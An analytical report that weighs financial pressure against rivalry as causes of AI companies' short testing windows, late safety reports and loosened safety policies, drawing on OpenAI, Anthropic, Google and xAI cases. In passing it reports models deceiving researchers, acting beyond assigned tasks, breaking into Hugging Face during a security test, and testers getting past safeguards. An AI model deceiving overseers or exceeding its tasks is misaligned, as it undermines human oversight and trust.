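The testers in the table do different work, so it is safer to compare one tester's time with one company's models than to read the whole table as a trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks that November. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models was about a week for two releases and then three working days for Opus 4.6.

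Opus 4.6 is also the clearest case of testing left undone. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February 2026, one of the two days on which both it and OpenAI had launches. Launching without the assessment is consistent with racing, but also with Anthropic considering its own tests sufficient. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have waited if Apollo had asked for another month.

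Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods. Among the recent models, only GPT-5 comes close, with METR first receiving access four weeks before launch.

Chen included only models with a published or approximate testing duration and left out many others that outsiders tested for an unknown length of time. His durations measure how long outside testers had access, which can be longer than the time they spent working, and exclude the company's internal tests. The biggest limitation for questions about money is that the compilation can't show whether companies with large profits from other businesses give testers more time than companies that depend on investors. Google has one entry, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outsiders tested for "a number of weeks" in 2024, and Meta, Microsoft and xAI have none.

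### Attributing delays from public sources

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, addresses a different question but shows how to attribute causes more carefully. It examines how often AI companies released models later in Europe than in the United States, and why. The researchers first listed 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK.

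The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases in the dataset. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine to other factors such as limited computing power, language support and product readiness. The remaining three fell into neither group.

The method has two strengths that most accusations about rushed launches lack. The researchers started from a full list, so they also counted the releases that went smoothly. They also had a benchmark for each date, because the American release shows when the company was ready to sell the same model. The company's finances and rivals were the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so a gap between the dates probably had a local cause, but nobody has such a benchmark for financial pressure.

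The researchers call these attributions tentative and say that regulation was the primary cause but not necessarily the only one. A company that dislikes a law also has a reason to blame it for a delay. News coverage can omit these qualifications. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reported the 56 cases without the word "tentatively".

The dataset averages one release every 7.8 days across the four companies, which gives another base rate. If each company made a quarter of the releases, any one of them would have had a 76% chance of a rival release in a given 15-day window. That is close to the figure from Evertune's list, although GovAI's period includes quieter early years.

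### GPT-4o and the 2025 report on shortened testing

In individual cases, it helps to ask whether the company moved the date, who knew about the funding event at the time, and what the company skipped.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Google announces that date well in advance, so OpenAI's managers could plan around it. OpenAI's next large funding round closed in October, nearly five months later. The timing therefore suggests that competition with Google influenced the launch date more than fundraising did, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI brought the launch forward.

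According to the system card that Chen quotes, outside testers worked on versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June. OpenAI released the model about six weeks before this testing ended. Some of the late testing may have concerned the new voice features, which OpenAI held back until later in the year, so the dates may not show that OpenAI sold a product before finishing the tests on it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave evaluators only days to test its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which relays the report, says OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests of nearly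 final models.

Financial pressure could also explain the short testing windows. On 31 March 2025, less than two weeks before the report, OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round that valued it at $300 billion. But testing windows were already short before that round, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024. o1-preview also launched three weeks before a funding round closed in October 2024, but rounds were so frequent that this timing is weak evidence of financial pressure.

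The contrast between six months and a few days also exaggerates the change. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, but Chen found no published figure for how long each of them had access. The length of a whole testing programme isn't comparable with the time one evaluator had with one version. METR's time with OpenAI's models increased over the next two launches. This doesn't refute the testers who complained, since METR's access is weak evidence about OpenAI's internal tests for biological risks.

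The United States had no binding rules on testing when the report appeared. By May 2026, the Trump administration was moving towards mandatory evaluation of frontier models after eighteen months of opposing regulation, according to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026).

Testing windows have remained short despite the change in politics. In July 2026, some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share one limited connection to the model and soon hit usage caps. Larger tests also need more computing power, which has become expensive, so cost can limit testing even when no one is rushing a launch. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators depend on companies granting access voluntarily and have to stay on their "good side", which makes it risky to demand more time.

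### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, then released the model to the public on 9 July. The Trump administration had asked for the staggered release, according to press reports cited in *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (Riley, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview. He hoped to release the model more widely "a couple of weeks later".

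OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering on 8 June and made a major launch 18 days later, while its leaders were still debating when to list. The government's review added a step, and the wider launch came later than OpenAI could have managed alone. Someone looking only at the dates might instead conclude that OpenAI had hurried to impress investors.

This delay also doesn't prove that OpenAI didn't care about the money, because a company that cared only about sales would probably have complied too. Altman described the staggered release as the fastest route to a broad one. The government had also forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June, so OpenAI could see what might happen to a company that displeased the government.

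### OpenAI's postponed share offering

The date of a share offering isn't itself a safety decision, but OpenAI's case shows how a company's explanation can change over time.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was reportedly pushing to delay the company's share offering until 2027, while Altman wanted to list in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027*. PitchBook (2026) reports that on 25 June advisers offered management a choice between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to justify the full $1 trillion. Quartz (2026) notes that $1 trillion was nearly $270 billion above OpenAI's valuation in its last private funding round.

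Altman called going public at a valuation below $1 trillion a "nonstarter", according to a New York Times account relayed in The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. Advisers worried about volatile technology shares and about SpaceX, whose shares had fallen from a high of $202 to $153 soon after listing. OpenAI was also losing a lot of money, and the number of ChatGPT users had stalled at around 900 million.

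In an interview on 11 September, Altman gave a different reason for delaying the IPO. He said that with everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). According to the headline of Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, markets weren't to blame.

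If the New York Times account is right, OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 share offering eleven weeks before Altman gave the safety reason, so the safety events of late summer can't explain why it first considered waiting. They may still have persuaded it to wait. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and in early September a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had set off calls to slow AI development. Altman's reason could also mean either that OpenAI needed to concentrate on safety or that frightened investors would pay less for the shares.

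PitchBook points out that OpenAI had never committed to an IPO date, so nobody can say for certain that the date moved. Still, the delay counts against the view that OpenAI was simply racing its rivals, because it let Anthropic have the advantage of listing first. An adviser quoted in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* explained that the first company to list sets the terms on which investors compare its rivals.

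### Models that OpenAI delayed or shelved

In July 2025 OpenAI publicly postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The release had been planned for the following week, but Altman said the team needed more time to test high-risk areas and gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks late. Even a company short of money might have waited, because OpenAI was giving the model away, so the delay lost it few sales, and it could never have recalled the model once people had downloaded it.

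Delaying a flagship is more expensive. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next flagship, Astra. It expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of such concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

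Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was therefore giving up time to its closest rival, the opposite of what a racing company would be expected to do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. At the summer's launch rate, there was about an 18% chance of a rival launch in the preceding two days, so the timing is slight evidence that rivalry helped to end the delay. OpenAI hadn't published an original release date, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was.

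On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its flagship model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

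OpenAI cancelled the model while collecting money for a funding round and shortly before its revenue levelled off. Its leaders probably knew about the round when they made the decision, and they certainly knew that a better flagship model would help sales. Of the cases here, this is the best evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put money first.

Two things weaken the cancellation as evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of money. The day after the announcement, OpenAI released an upgraded GPT-6 Sol, which it described as close to its flagship on professional work at a fraction of the cost, so it still had something new to sell. And after a summer of break-ins, releasing a model that had deceived its testers might have driven away customers and investors. Suppose that a company guided mainly by money would have shelved such a model 40% of the time, and one guided mainly by safety 90% of the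 time. The cancellation would then favour safety as the main motive by a little over 2 to 1.

Outsiders learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's failure only because OpenAI stopped the launch. If managers had quietly lowered the standard instead, the model would have come out in October as planned, and the release date would have looked normal.

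## Safety reports that are late, thin or missing

Outsiders learn about a developer's tests mainly from its system card or other safety report. Because these reports are dated, outsiders can easily measure how late one was, but working out why is much harder.

### Measuring the delay

A safety report's delay is the number of days between the public's first access to the model and the report's first version. An investigator should also note the announced release date and any later edits to the report. Developers can revise a web page without announcing it, so it helps to save a copy the day the report appears.

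A safety report published on a model's announced release date can still be late, because people may already be using the model. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, the card came seven days after people began using the model. Gallagher's account draws on Watchtower, a public dashboard where the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them.

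A developer can also delay a report by the label it gives a model. Google called the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but the public could use it, so an investigator should measure the delay from that release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. An investigator can check such an explanation against the developer's own policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated a day after GPT-4.1's launch, covers every frontier model the company plans to release and any minor update that turns out to be much more capable. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases. OpenAI promises in the framework to publish results for "major deployments" but sets no deadline, so a slow report doesn't break the promise.

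| Model | First public access | Safety report | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | None by 9 April 2025 | At least 15 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No report |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | None by 17 July 2025 | At least 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google) | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |
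| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna update (OpenAI) | October 2026 | 7 October 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | Mid-November 2026 | Public by 21 November 2026 | Unknown, but short |

The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are minimums, because they stop on the day journalists reported the missing cards. The table is also biased toward problem cases, since journalists and watchdogs rarely write about a card that arrives on time. Still, OpenAI's practice has changed. In April 2025 it published no card for a new model, and eighteen months later it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a full safety report on an update to existing models.

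A report published on time can still be thin. Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics faulted Meta's report on Llama 4 for being short and lacking detail. Length is a crude measure. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to score completeness instead in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They had three language models label each topic in a developer's documents as detailed, mentioned or absent, and used the majority label. xAI and Anthropic both scored roughly 80%. Such a score can show that a developer wrote about deception, but not that its tests for deception were any good.

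### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) on the day it launched the coding model, so the argument was about what the report contained. OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time. A High model removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, which covered competition puzzles, real flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI wrote that these results didn't prove the model was High, but that it couldn't rule this out and was taking precautions.

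For a model at that level, the framework requires strong security and protection against misuse by customers. It also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", in case a model deceives OpenAI's staff or sabotages their work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI went ahead without these misalignment safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke California's SB 53, which has made such frameworks binding since January 2026.

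Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

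The framework's wording gives OpenAI some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in its table, but in the column that describes the risk. The next column lists the required safeguards without that condition. A second table requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy is also rated High in any category. OpenAI could argue that this rule would be pointless for cybersecurity if a High rating there triggered those safeguards by itself. But the rule would still have a purpose for biology, where a High rating alone doesn't trigger them.

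The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. Ten months before anyone had a stake in the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggers this kind of safeguard. Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also found the text unambiguous.

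The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since its less advanced predecessor had topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson said that internal experts had confirmed the result. OpenAI had assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it couldn't rule it out, yet it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't measure that well.

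No regulator has publicly ruled on the allegation. In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September over a separate matter, the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November the state sued, accusing OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, but the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law instead of SB 53. OpenAI had promised to clarify the disputed wording, and by August it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

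The evidence suggests that OpenAI was more rushed than short of cash. It launched the model on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Nolan describes it as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. The disputed safeguards concerned OpenAI's internal use of the model, so skipping them would mainly have helped its own engineers work faster. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale. That meant giving up some income, though paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model from the first day.

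### xAI's honesty limit

xAI's first framework, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. Gallagher reports that this version set a definite limit: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own earlier answers when a prompt pushes it to lie.

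One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. This could be honest reasoning about the product, since programmers don't usually ask a coding tool for its opinions. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding agents, which act on a user's computer instead of just answering questions. A programmer also needs to know whether an agent ran the tests it reported as passed.

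The explanation would be more convincing if xAI's August policy had included an exception for coding models, but Gallagher mentions none. The release came only a week after the policy, so xAI probably either knew the model's score when it adopted the limit or hadn't checked. Neither possibility is specific evidence of financial pressure. A company short of cash might have ignored the limit, but so might one whose policy staff and engineers didn't talk to each other. SB 53 was not yet in force, and xAI faced no known penalty.

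xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A result just below a limit looks suspicious, but one such result is weak evidence. If a test has 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone could separate 49% from 51%. A run of models that all finished just below 50% would be better evidence that xAI was adjusting its models, or its tests, until they passed.

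### Telling unpublished tests from unperformed ones

A developer may have run safety tests even if it hasn't published a report. Google told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a model card was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't published one. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that after the release, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but hadn't published the results. Both statements came from interested parties, and neither included figures.

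A missing safety report is still some evidence that a developer skipped important tests. Suppose an outsider initially sees a 15% chance of this, and that 90% of developers that skipped the tests have published no report two weeks after launch, compared with 30% of those that ran them. Two weeks without a report then raises the probability of skipped tests to (0.15 × 0.9) ÷ (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.3), or about 35%, so it is still more likely that the developer ran the tests and hasn't published the results.

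A late report often contains the best evidence of why it was late. If it gives test dates before the launch and names the version that the public received, the delay was probably in writing or approving the report. Test dates after the launch suggest that the developer released the model before testing it. If the report gives no dates or version numbers, readers can't tell from it which happened.

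Those details matter even when a report is on time. In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the filter meant to block dangerous hacking requests. They tested it between December 2025 and January 2026, with earlier models behind the filter. OpenAI disclosed this and judged that newer versions were unlikely to change the results significantly. A reader who saw only the number of hours could assume that the testers had worked with the released model.

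Outside testers can confirm that some safety work took place. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the UK institute found a general way past the safeguards in about ten hours. Google didn't answer when Fortune asked whether either government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Asking the company specific questions also helps. Google's Deep Think update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out additional safety evaluations before launch. If the second answer is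 accurate, the tests existed and Google hadn't published them. Asking for the date of each test and the exact model version would have been even more useful.

### Why reports are late

A safety report can be late even if the developer ran all its tests. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation needs dedicated staff and depends on engineers, safety researchers and communications teams who usually work separately. They add that companies in a hurry often treat documentation as secondary to the product, and that disclosing training details can help competitors.

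These causes should produce different patterns over several releases. If the writing team is too small, delays should grow when the company launches several models close together, but the reports should be thorough once they appear. Legal review should also slow other sensitive publications and remove admissions from the text. An indifferent company may publish only after a journalist asks. Most accusations concern a single release, which isn't enough for outsiders to see these patterns.

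Only the first of these causes has an obvious link to cash, and that link doesn't hold for a very profitable company like Google. Ten extra writers at $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million a year, which Google could easily afford, so a cash shortage doesn't explain its delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and xAI, which depended on investors, also had late or missing reports in 2025. Since companies with such different finances behaved alike, a shared cause is more plausible than a cash shortage at each.

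Competition is one possible explanation. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on these companies to be first had grown. Politics is another. The Trump administration had rescinded the previous government's executive order on AI and was promising lighter regulation, so every company had less to fear from breaking a promise made to the Biden White House.

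Google's managers may also have rushed the launch to protect the share price, if they feared that investors saw the company losing to ChatGPT. A rushed launch would explain why the report wasn't ready on the first day. It explains less well why Google still hadn't published one two weeks later, when the model was already getting attention and a report would not have delayed anything.

Anthropic also depended on investors, yet it launched Opus 4.6 with a 212-page system card (Mowshowitz, *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*), which makes it harder to blame a lack of cash for late or thin reports. But a long report can also be good business for a company that sells itself as careful, so publishing one promptly doesn't prove that money had no influence on Anthropic.

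### Missing reports since January 2026

Until 2026, an American developer that published no safety report broke at most a voluntary promise. Google and OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 to report on their most powerful models. xAI hadn't joined that pledge, but it signed a similar one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither pledge allowed a government to fine a company for a missing report.

SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report by the time they launch a new or substantially modified frontier model. A missing report therefore suggests that the company either believes the law doesn't cover the model or is taking a legal risk. Regulators can also now check a company's claim that a model isn't a frontier model, because the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). Developers rarely publish how many operations they used, so outsiders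 usually still have to estimate the number.

The fines are too small to change a launch decision by themselves. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. At a revenue run rate of $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in that much in under eleven minutes. A company that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than delay a flagship model by a day, unless it feared lawsuits or losing customers. A missing report is now more serious evidence than it was in 2025, but the law doesn't make a financial motive a more likely explanation than haste or carelessness.

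Publishing a report on time is now weaker evidence of a company's attitude to safety, because careless developers have to publish them too. Some documents now follow the law's language closely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control partly as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which is almost exactly how Skadden summarises the statute.

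The law also gives companies a reason to write less. The Midas Project built much of its case against OpenAI on admissions near the end of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, where OpenAI volunteered that its wording was ambiguous and its autonomy tests were weak. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance, but a cautious lawyer could still advise leaving such admissions out. If they disappear from future cards, outsiders will struggle to tell whether OpenAI fixed the problems or stopped mentioning them.

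## Policy reversals set against contracts and revenue

AI companies revise their published policies almost as often as they revise their models, and outsiders can compare the old and new texts line by line. The investigator uses archived copies to date each change, then lists the contracts won or lost, funding rounds, revenue news, legal deadlines and rivals' announcements from the surrounding months. The investigator also records the clauses that the company tightened, to avoid picking only the cases that suggest financial pressure.

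Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is the easiest to study in this way. Anthropic (2026) publishes every version with its date and notes on the changes. It also provides a redline (a copy with the edits marked) for several versions, but not for version 3.0, which replaced the whole text.

| Version | Effective date | What became looser | What became tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
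| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of every three; a broader escape clause | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
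| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general commitment to pause; stronger future security becomes a recommendation | Regular risk reports, which also cover some internal models |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Nothing | Nothing of substance (it clarifies that Anthropic may still choose to pause) |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Nothing | Anthropic's independent trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
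| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Unclear: a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear, for the same reason |

Four of these versions loosened something and four tightened something, but this count gives every clause the same weight, even though a commitment to stop training matters more than a trust's right to approve reviewers.

The dates can show whether a company relaxed a rule just before it took effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. The same month, version 2.2 of its policy removed employees with regular access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic said that few employees could steal the weights and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but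 the change also made the standard easier to meet. Critics were already complaining of a trend, in posts such as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set capability thresholds and listed the safeguards a model needed once it reached each one. If a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, Anthropic would not train another model as capable or more so: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

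Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) splits the safeguards into the company's own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. When a model could greatly accelerate research, Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe.

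Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less, but under the new policy it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. Because the promise it gave up was about future models, the cost of keeping it is hard to estimate.

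Anthropic's official explanation (Anthropic, 2026) gives three reasons: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND said the security level needed to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, put more emphasis on rivals. He told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

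Holden Karnofsky helped invent this type of policy in 2023 and led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says he had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting sales severely enough to have a similar effect.

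Karnofsky writes that declaring a model over one of those thresholds "could be extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. An employee has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is good evidence that the harm a pause would do to the company put pressure on safety assessments. It is weaker evidence about the kind of harm, because a pause would have reduced revenue and let rivals get ahead, and "damaging" covers both.

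Karnofsky believes that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist, encourage its competitors, and probably help them raise money and recruit. That objection would still apply if Anthropic had unlimited cash. But he also says he wants as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain", because expensive rules with small benefits create a backlash against safety work. He therefore explicitly considered commercial cost, although he presents limiting it as a way to improve safety.

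The new text is also better explained by competition with other developers than by a shortage of money. Both remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing, not on Anthropic's revenue or cash. A company that mainly wanted to protect its sales would have had little reason to promise a delay while it was in the lead, when it would have the most to sell. But that promise may constrain Anthropic very little, because it rarely knows enough about competitors' unreleased models to be sure of a lead. Karnofsky considers both the benefits and the drawbacks of these clauses to be small.

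### The February funding round

Critics have noticed that Anthropic dropped the commitment the same month it raised $30 billion. GIC (2026), the Singaporean fund that co-led the investment, announced the deal on 12 February at a valuation of $380 billion, twelve days before version 3.0 took effect.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy's history with Anthropic's valuation. The commitment to pause was in place when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in 2023 and $183 billion in September 2025. Anthropic had dropped it by the time it was worth $380 billion, and filed for a share offering after reaching $965 billion. The article concludes that a fast-growing company will abandon any commitment that becomes a disadvantage, but accepts that the dates can't show intent.

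These figures are weak evidence of a financial motive. Anthropic's value rose at every step the article lists, so any later decision, good or bad, came at a higher valuation. The February date isn't very surprising either. Anthropic announced two funding rounds in the first half of 2026, on 12 February and 28 May. From 1 January to 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 62 of the 189 days were within 15 days of an announcement. If the policy dates were unrelated to the funding rounds, one or two of the year's five versions would be expected to fall on those days, and two did, versions 3.0 and 3.3. Version 3.3 came two days before the much larger May round and attracted far less criticism than version 3.0.

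The timing is also evidence against a cash shortage. Anthropic had just received $30 billion when it weakened the policy, so it could pay its bills without dropping the commitment. A need to satisfy investors is harder to rule out, since a pause lasting years would have ended the growth they had just paid for. They may also have known about the planned change before they invested.

Gallagher's critique offers a better argument for financial pressure, because it rests on a prediction. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, since the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not accept commitments that reduced their returns. Nineteen months later Anthropic discarded the central commitment. But rivalry alone could have led to the same prediction, so its success doesn't favour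 financial pressure over rivalry as the explanation. Distinguishing the two would require evidence that investors or suppliers objected to the commitment, and none of these accounts provides any.

An Anthropic announcement on 10 February may explain the timing better than the funding round does. The company said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Reaching that threshold would not have required a pause if ASL-3 security was in place. Still, the company was getting closer to the levels where its old promises would become expensive to keep, and Karnofsky thought that a change at the last possible moment would look worse.

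### A separate document for California

If Anthropic had used the RSP to comply with SB 53, its commitment to pause could have become legally enforceable in January 2026. Instead, shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the RSP, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. In her view, the law now enforces this vague document instead of the detailed RSP.

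The legal deadline explains the date of the compliance framework but not that of version 3.0, which came almost two months after the law took effect. By then, Anthropic could rewrite the RSP without changing the document it relied on for legal compliance. Karnofsky had been working towards a looser RSP for most of 2025, so at least some people at the company probably expected the rewrite when they prepared the compliance framework. It is unknown whether they separated the documents for that reason. Anthropic's stated reason is that the RSP should focus on the most severe risks and not try to cover every legal obligation.

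Avoiding liability is another motive, separate from needing revenue or fearing a rival. A very rich company with no competitors might still keep an ambitious promise out of a legally binding document.

### The Pentagon's terms

Two days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic refused a demand from one of its largest public customers, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, declined to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He argued that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that current AI is too unreliable for such weapons.

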